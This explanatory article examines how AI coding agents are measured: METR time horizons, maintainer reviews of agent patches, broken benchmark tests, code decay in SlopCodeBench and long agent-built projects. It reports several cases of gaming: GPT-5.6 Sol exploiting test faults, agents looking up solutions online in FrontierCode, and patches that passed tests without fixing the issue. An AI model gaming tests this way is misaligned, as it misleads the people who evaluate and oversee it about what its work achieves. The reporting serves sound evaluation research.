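METR pays skilled people to try most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a sliding score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

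Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, t is the task length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

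The curve also shows how much the horizon shrinks when users want more reliability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope, β, of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 / 0.6 is about 2.3 doublings, so tasks must be about five times shorter than those the agent completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues similarly measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

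The gap between a model's time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon on METR's older set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which is a nearly elevenfold difference.

Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, suggests that developers may need code to be right 95 to 99% of the time before they can accept it without much checking. He offers this as a possible explanation for disappointing productivity results, but nobody has measured the threshold. If β were 0.6 at every success rate, the 95% horizon would be about one-thirtieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 95% horizon of about 24 minutes. METR has too few tasks to measure horizons reliably at such high success rates.

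### Recent values and their limits

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, but the estimate is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

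The main problem is a shortage of very long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks in the whole set take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, few remain to show where it would start to fail.

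Cheating makes the estimates less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests so often that its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

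In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new tasks.

### What a 16-hour horizon means

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would probably succeed at about half of the METR tasks that take a skilled newcomer 16 hours, usually in much less time.

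A success is a result that reaches the pass mark in an automatic check on a self-contained task with clear instructions, so it doesn't show that the agent's work is as good as an expert's. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software engineers may look after projects for months or years. His first objection is fair, but METR also publishes 80% horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours.

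Naam compares such figures with real research work inside AI companies, where the tasks agents can usually complete are much shorter. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Some of this gap may come from how well the person knows the code. Four hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's code. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the two results could be closer than they look. The gap for Google is about 27 times, which is too large for familiarity alone to explain. The comparisons also involve different models and kinds of work, so they are only a rough check.

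### Equal hours and equal cost

There is a good case that short tests are fair, because speed is valuable in itself. If a payment system has failed, its owner needs a decent repair in two hours more than an excellent one next week. A test that gives everyone the same short deadline measures the ability to produce that kind of repair.

Many tests set deadlines for reasons unrelated to when anyone needs the program. Hume cut the hiring test from four hours to two mainly to make it easier to schedule. If nobody needs the program within two hours, a better comparison lets each competitor decide when to stop. To do this, METR (2026) proposes subtracting the cost of the work from the score and finding the amount of work that gives each competitor the best net result.

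Suppose that each hour of delay in the invented model subtracts one point from the score. The person should then stop after about 21 hours with a net score of 71, and the agent with a ceiling of 60 should stop after about 4 hours with 55. If each hour subtracts three points, the agent wins by 48 to 39. Speed can therefore justify choosing the weaker program, but only if the penalty for delay is large enough.

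An AI agent and a programmer given equal time can also cost very different amounts. Sakana AI's winning entry in AtCoder's four-hour contest cost about $1,300. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes for speedrun contributors, that would pay a programmer for nearly nine hours.

METR has tried to compare people and agents at equal cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

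Two experienced contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun gave METR estimates that imply each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour, costing roughly $2,500. METR warns that the true cost could be much higher or lower. It then ran agents on a version that volunteers had already improved many times, with a budget of about $10,000 per run. Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the project so far.

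Computer time for experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks a better set-up could make each gain much cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the largest gain the agents reached. The trial left out newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR points out that if agents' gains no longer run out faster than people's, the two cost curves won't cross and the expenditure horizon will have no meaning.

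On more ordinary tasks, agents can have an even greater advantage over people when both have equal budgets than when both have equal hours. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. An agent could therefore fail many times and still cost less than a person, provided that someone can check the results cheaply. Ord raises the possibility that agents' costs are growing faster than their horizons, which would make them less competitive over time, but Redwood finds that their cost relative to a person's has not increased.

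## Patches that pass the tests, judged by the people who maintain the software

METR asked maintainers to review agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified to find out how far test scores differ from maintainers' judgement. It published the results in March 2026.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues. Two of them maintain the machine learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

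The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and, as they normally would, either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written it. METR helped the agents a little by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

### The human baseline

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over minor problems.

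METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept an agent's patches for 34% of the issues, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The division gives the right answer if maintainers reject a good patch 32% of the time, whoever wrote it, and never accept a bad one. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%. So maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the patches that passed the tests, or nearly three in five after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed.

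The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it could easily be wrong by 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even a baseline of 55% would leave a gap of about 16 points, and a baseline of 81% would widen it to about 30. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on these tasks when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extend the curve beyond those lengths.

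None of this shows that an expert's first draft would have done better, because the human patches in the baseline had already been through review and the agents' patches had not.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. The most serious was that the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs of its own. Another was that the patch fixed the issue but broke something else. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

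The reasons maintainers rejected patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without doing the job. Claude Opus 4 got few additional patches accepted. It improved mainly because patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

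METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. If this pattern lasted, benchmarks would exaggerate progress more each year. But the evidence is weak, because the standard error is 5.5 points, so the true difference could well be zero, and the trend lines are based on only five models.

The result also depends heavily on GPT-5, which came late in the period and wrote poor-quality code. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark on release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score, the opposite of the overall result. METR is much more confident about the size of the gap than about whether it is growing.

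### Larger changes and the time to repair them

The SWE-bench fixes that METR used were short, averaging about 17 lines. An earlier METR study, published in August 2025, was smaller but used larger changes, and the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. It used 18 issues from two open-source projects, 15 from the huge JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

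An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests on 38% (±19 points) of these issues. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests written | 4 | 10 |
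| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 | 7 |

One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though a computer stores it as several codes. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but it included new code for counting characters when the project already had a function for that, and it checked the inputs unnecessarily. The agent also did not include adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

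METR estimated that the four patches that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the developers had needed for an issue. The average over all 15 patches was 42 minutes. If these estimates are right, an agent's patch could still save a maintainer a good deal of coding, even though none of the 15 was usable as it stood.

The estimates are very rough, however. METR's staff, who know the projects less well than the maintainers do, made them by comparing each patch with the human version. A maintainer also has to find the faults before repairing them. The tasks came from the METR trial in which experienced developers took longer when they used AI tools.

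Both projects are also unusually strict, because they have hundreds of contributors and would soon become hard to manage without firm rules on documentation and formatting. A small company with three programmers might have merged some of these patches the same day.

### Better instructions and newer models

METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. That seems plausible for missing documentation, which an agent can add when asked. But METR had told Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a general prompt, to run the project's style checks, and three of the four patches that passed the tests still had formatting, style or type errors. METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might work better.

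The age of the models is a bigger problem for applying these results today. The newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026.

The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe 150 tasks they built with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers wrote down the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Automated tests check some of these conditions, and a language model judges others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Each agent receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

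A patch that breaks any essential condition scores zero. Other patches score between 0 and 100%, depending on how many of the conditions they meet. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest when the benchmark came out in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Since a patch can't score more than 100%, at least 51.8% of Opus 4.8's patches on the full set must have met every essential condition.

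In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. The result on the screen is the same for now, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made it an essential condition that the whole warning go through the function, so the patch failed.

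A strong 2026 model made this mistake even though it had the project's guidelines. But it is hard to judge what the scores mean for agents in general, because Cognition deliberately chose difficult tasks, keeps most of them private, and gives no scores for human programmers. METR's maintainers refused 32% of patches that their own projects had merged, so an expert working without feedback might also score well below 100%.

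The June scores are somewhat out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a revised version gives a score of zero to runs in which the agent used the internet unfairly, for example by looking up the solution. Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Benchmark tests can also be too strict, which makes agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

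In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool show the types that programmers write in their Python code. The tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the original developer added but the task description never mentions. An agent that does everything in the description but gives its function a different name will fail.

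In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. For example, the developer of a mathematics library fixed three separate problems in one pull request, but the benchmark described only the third. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The Decoder applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had audited only tasks that were hard for its model, where bad tests are more likely. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. The Decoder also pointed out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which its rivals do well. The tasks are public, though, so anyone can check the examples.

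These faults make the benchmark's newest scores look odd. A system that scores 97% fails only about 15 tasks. If nobody has repaired the tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible. Some of those passes may be good guesses about how a project names things. Others probably come from memory, since the original fixes are public and models train on public code.

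OpenAI found direct signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was not in the task description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions.

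OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a group of engineers found 249.

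Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Weak tests were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the automated review put the figure at 4.1%. A score of 80% on such a benchmark could therefore be too high or too low.

Overly strict tests affect one part of METR's maintainer study, its assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that had failed the tests. METR showed maintainers 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was not random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that the problem is more common on difficult tasks. But strict tests can't explain why maintainers turned down about half of the patches that had passed.

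### Checking the structure of code automatically

Reviews by maintainers are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate part of the judgement. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 21 small C++ projects, each with a task that tempts the programmer to take a shortcut. A solution has to pass both ordinary tests of whether the program works and a hidden check of how the code is organised.

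The simplest task involves a function called `add`, which adds two numbers. In C++, a programmer has to declare what type of number a function accepts, and whole numbers and decimals are different types. The task is to make `add` work with four types over three steps. One solution is to write a separate copy of the function for each type. The other is a template, a single definition from which the computer produces a version for any type.

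Both solutions give the right answers, but the copying approach needs another copy for every new type, and any later change to the function has to be made in all of them. The hidden check therefore accepts only the template. Zhu and colleagues report that 17 of the 23 systems they tested wrote the copies and passed all the ordinary tests, although a table in the same paper lists 13 such failures.

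This example is clear, but the duplication may not do much damage, since the function is one line long and some maintainers would probably accept four copies of it. A more realistic task is to add a new way to type search filters, such as "status=open, priority=3", to a program that already has code for reading and checking filters. A good solution passes the new text to the existing code, while a shortcut repeats the checks in a second place. If the rules for filters change later, somebody has to remember to update both places. None of the 23 systems solved this task.

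On average, the systems solved 36.2% of the tasks. The best two, agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 12 of 21, or 57.1%. The eleven agents averaged 45.0%, compared with 28.2% for the twelve models without an agent's tools.

Most of the failures had little to do with maintainability. In about half of all results, the program did not work properly or could not be built. Only 13.3% of results passed the ordinary tests but failed the check on structure, though that is more than a quarter of those that passed the ordinary tests. The agents could read files but not run anything, so they could not test their own code as they normally would, and the 36.2% success rate probably understates what they can do.

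The hidden checks can also be too strict. Several of them search the code for particular words or patterns, so they may reject a sound design that the people who wrote the checks didn't think of, much like the test that required `get_annotation`. Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this by running each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses. They ran each system only once per task. They also report no results for human programmers, so the scores can't show whether an expert would have avoided the shortcuts.

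The systems solved 53.5% of single-step tasks but only 20.6% of tasks with several steps, where each step built on the code they had written in the one before. An early shortcut can make later steps harder, as when a system that has copied `add` twice keeps copying it. But longer tasks also give more chances for ordinary mistakes. If each of three steps had an independent 53.5% chance of success, a system would complete all three only about 15% of the time, so the lower score does not prove that the earlier code made later steps harder.

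## Projects in which agents keep extending their own code

Copying a function instead of reusing it causes an agent no problems until the function has to change. To test whether agents run into such problems, a benchmark has to make them extend their own code as new requirements are added. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. Its first version had only 20 problems and 93 stages, so older reports give different scores.

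### One program, five sets of requirements

In one problem, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code. The requirements arrive in five instalments:

1. Search Python files for an exact piece of text or for a regular expression, which is a pattern of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code, with placeholders that can stand for any expression.
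4. Add selector rules, which pick out particular parts of a program, and automatic fixes.
5. Search Go, Rust and Java files.

The tool can treat code as plain text until the third instalment, when it has to handle structural rules such as `$X == $X`, which matches every place where a program compares something with itself. This requires a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, and each language has its own grammar.

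An agent that hard-coded Python's details into its search function has to restructure that function to support JavaScript and C++, and again to support Go, Rust and Java, whereas an agent that gave each language a separate component only has to add components.

The agent can't see later requirements in advance. At each checkpoint it receives the new requirements and the files it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design from the code. It has two hours and no spending limit. The requirements describe only the program's inputs and outputs, and hidden tests check only those, so the agent can organise the code as it likes.

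In one solution, the function that finds matches in a file had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. It had a separate branch for each type of rule and handled almost every decision in the program.

### How the benchmark measures decline

Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline, which they call structural erosion and verbosity. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, they first give every function a mass:

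mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Erosion is then the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Here is an invented program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the files | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Read the rules | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
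| Print the results | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only the first function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 120/152, or 0.79.

The cut-off can make the measure change abruptly in small programs. If a programmer split the search function into two 50-line functions with complexities of 7 and 6, erosion would fall from 0.79 to zero. A reviewer might well prefer the split version, but the code would hardly have improved that much.

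Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. For example, one solution checked whether a list of matches was empty before adding it to the results, although adding an empty list changes nothing. The researchers based these patterns partly on verbose code they had seen agents write, so the measure may detect agents' bad habits more reliably than people's.

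### What happened as the programs grew

The researchers tested 15 models, mostly in the model developers' own coding tools. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. No agent solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%).

That low figure is largely due to the scoring. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover features the requirements mention or show, at 66.8% of checkpoints, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed them at 67.3%. When the tests for error handling and less obvious cases also count, GPT-5.5's share falls to 28.1%, and adding the tests from earlier checkpoints lowers it to 14.8%. A single bug that the agent never fixes can therefore make it fail every later checkpoint.

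The researchers also excluded problems that leading agents could solve in one go. They report no attempts by people, so the 14.8% can't be compared with an expert's score.

The change within a run is more informative. The pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Some of this may be because later requirements are harder. But the code also became more complex. The average program began with 3.6 functions with a complexity of at least 10 and ended with 23.7, and the complexity of its most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.

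A problem called forge, in which the agent writes a tool for managing computing resources, shows how this happens. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a main function of 38 lines and a complexity of 13, which used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had dropped the library's option reader and written the same pair of branches for each of seven options, though one shared helper would have been enough. The function's mass under the erosion formula rose from about 80 to about 1,425.

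Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more frequent.

### The same measures on human code

Orlanski and colleagues ran both measures on 473 open-source Python repositories. On average, the agents' code had 2.0 times as much erosion and 2.3 times as much verbosity as the human code.

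| Code | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 473 human repositories | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Human hobby projects | – | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Major human projects | – | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Average of agents' checkpoints | – | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, default instructions | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, told to write clean code | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, default instructions | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
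| GPT-5.4, told to write clean code | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, default instructions | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to write clean code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

People's code also gets worse over time. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human repositories and 75.5% of the agents' runs. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories and 77% of the agents' runs, though the human erosion figure covers only 196 of the 473 repositories.

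The agents' code got worse much faster than the human repositories' code, with verbosity growing 6.6 times as quickly per checkpoint and erosion 5 times as quickly. These rates are hard to interpret because a checkpoint means different things for the two groups. An agent's checkpoint is a set of new requirements for a small program, while a human repository's is one of up to 30 commits that the researchers picked at random from the project's history. Program size also matters, since 200 clumsy lines added to a 500-line program make up 29% of the result, but only 0.4% if added to a 50,000-line program.

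The human repositories are also maintained projects whose developers have had time to clean up their code. The fairest comparison would be with a person's first attempt at the same 36 problems, but that comparison is missing. Still, fame and size don't seem to explain the gap, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about the same as major ones.

Code can score high without being neglected. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate and largely repetitive file for each family of models. Scikit-learn, a large and mature project, has an erosion of 0.407, above the human average. Erosion also had almost no correlation with whether an agent passed the next checkpoint.

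Recent human commits may also contain AI-written code. This can't have affected the comparison much, because the repositories' scores barely moved after January 2024.

### Asking for clean code

The default instructions told the agents to satisfy the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do," so the agents had no reason to write tidy code. The researchers therefore tried a second set of instructions that asked for clean, documented code and warned against huge functions, heavy nesting and variables used only once.

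This cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, to well below the human average, and brought its verbosity close to the human level. The paper's abstract puts the improvement at up to a third, but its table shows more. The finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as people's therefore applies to agents that nobody has asked to write better code.

Part of the improvement comes from telling the agent what the measures count, but a real project could do the same in its guidelines. METR suggested that better instructions would help, and the evidence for that looks stronger here than it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

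The new instructions produced cleaner code, but GPT-5.5 solved only 18 checkpoints with them, down from 29. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 22 both times. The paper lists one run per model and set of instructions, so some of the difference may be chance. A third set of instructions, which made the agent plan before coding, also produced cleaner code, but all three models solved fewer checkpoints with it.

Telling agents to write clean code mostly improved their initial code, but quality still fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code with those instructions was better at the end of a problem than at the beginning.

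### Models since GPT-5.5

Newer models have hardly raised the share of checkpoints solved. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the leaderboard of a company that helps to fund the benchmark, listed these results among others in November 2026:

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 0.658 | 0.376 |
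| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.701 | 0.229 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 | 0.240 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is three checkpoints out of 196. Models have improved more on the core tests, which Claude Opus 5.5 passed at 74% of checkpoints. The newer models seem better at building the features the requirements describe, but not much better at getting every detail right and keeping it right.

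Both Astra and Opus 5.5 had lower erosion at the higher effort setting. They may have used some of the extra computing to reorganise code, but the leaderboard doesn't state which instructions each agent received. Its three entries for GPT-5.4 have erosion scores of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51, which match the three sets of instructions in the paper, so instructions alone can produce differences this large.

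Astra's verbosity score of 0.158, which would be better than the human average of 0.19, is doubtful. Verbosity counts lines that match wasteful patterns, and the leaderboard lists about 83% of Astra's lines as matching them, so the score should be at least about 0.83. The scoring has also changed over time. In June 2026, Snorkel AI gave the same GPT-5.5 run a verbosity of 0.269.

### Building on real projects

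SlopCodeBench starts every agent with an empty folder, whereas *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on existing software. The SlopCodeBench paper cites this benchmark by its earlier name, EvoClaw. Deng, Chen and colleagues took a stretch of history between releases from each of seven open-source projects and used Claude Opus 4.5 to group the commits into milestones, each serving one purpose. People then checked the 98 milestones, which average 570 lines of code.

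Some milestones depend on others, as when a new export format needs a data reader that an earlier milestone introduced. The agent works through them in an order that respects these dependencies, building each one on the code it has already written. A mistake in the data reader therefore remains when the agent starts on the export format, unless the agent fixes it first.

Leading models scored over 80% on isolated tasks, but when the tasks formed a continuous stream, the highest score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The 38.03% score combines how completely an agent adds new features with how well it avoids breaking old ones. Gemini 3 Pro completed the largest share of milestones in full, at 13.37%.

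Changes in the scores during a run help explain the drop. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but their ability to keep the old ones working levelled off. Errors then appeared faster than the agents fixed them and spread to the milestones that depended on the faulty code, until progress stalled. Agents that explored the code and tested their changes carefully kept making progress for longer.

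A milestone can fail because an earlier feature is missing or wrong, however tidy the code around it is, so this result doesn't prove that messy code slowed the agents down. It also isn't a direct comparison with human developers. The projects' own developers completed these milestones, since the benchmark comes from their work, but they could use reviews and reports from users along the way.

*SWE-CI* (2026) similarly defines maintainability as whether later changes to the code work. Agents start from an old version of a Python project and must change it until it passes the tests of a later version. As *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) explains, an "architect" agent looks at the failing tests and the code and writes down what is missing, and a "programmer" agent then makes the changes. The benchmark reruns the tests and repeats the cycle until they all pass or the agents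 run out of rounds.

This is much more help than SlopCodeBench gives, because the architect can see which tests the code fails. The changes are also smaller, averaging around 60 lines. Even so, the 20 models in the study struggled to keep the code in good order over many rounds, and particularly to avoid breaking working features. Orlanski and colleagues point out that SWE-CI may also give agents an advantage because its projects are public and the models' training data may include the later versions.

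### The C compiler

The agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler had the same problem. Their new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini thought the code fell well short of an expert's.

The agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions to produce the 100,000 lines, so each session added about 50 lines to the final program and cost about $10. They shared one repository and merged their changes without human involvement. Carlini's main contribution was the agents' setup. According to *Link* (2026), a summary of his post, he had to design the tests, working environment and feedback so that the agents could continue without him.

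C suits this kind of project unusually well because it has a written standard and large existing test suites, and anyone can check a result by compiling the same program with GCC. The agents could also check their work against real software, and the compiler can build Linux and the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. It has gaps, including the lack of a compiler for 16-bit x86 code.

A company that wants a new booking system has nothing like this to guide its agents. Someone would first have to decide what the system should do and write tests for it. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can work towards a well-defined result for two weeks, but weaker evidence about projects where the requirements are vague or keep changing.

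Carlini also tried the task with earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites. The size of project that agents can safely extend has probably increased again since Opus 4.6.

Willison (2026) summarises a review of the compiler by Chris Lattner, who argues that AI automates the writing of code, so designing and looking after software become more important. Lattner also expects AI to take over much of the work of translating programs between programming languages. Three months later, agents translated a program of more than half a million lines.

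### Moving Bun to another language

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for installing, packaging and testing them. Jarred Sumner began writing it in the programming language Zig in 2021, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 he had agents translate it into Rust, mainly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner described the project that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) and disclosed that he works for Anthropic.

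Crashes were one of Sumner's reasons for moving Bun from Zig to Rust. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he was tired of worrying about them, though he didn't blame Zig. Bun mixes manually managed memory with memory that is cleaned up automatically, and it is easy to make mistakes where the two interact. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that misuse memory, so it catches many of these mistakes before anyone runs the code.

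The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner divided the rewrite among four groups of 16 agents. For about two days, they translated the 535,496 lines of Zig without compiling anything, because compiling would have slowed them down. Every commit went through two further reviews specifically to find faults.

At the end of this stage, the whole program existed in Rust, but none of it compiled. The agents then spent about 12 hours on roughly 1,600 compiler errors, one component at a time.

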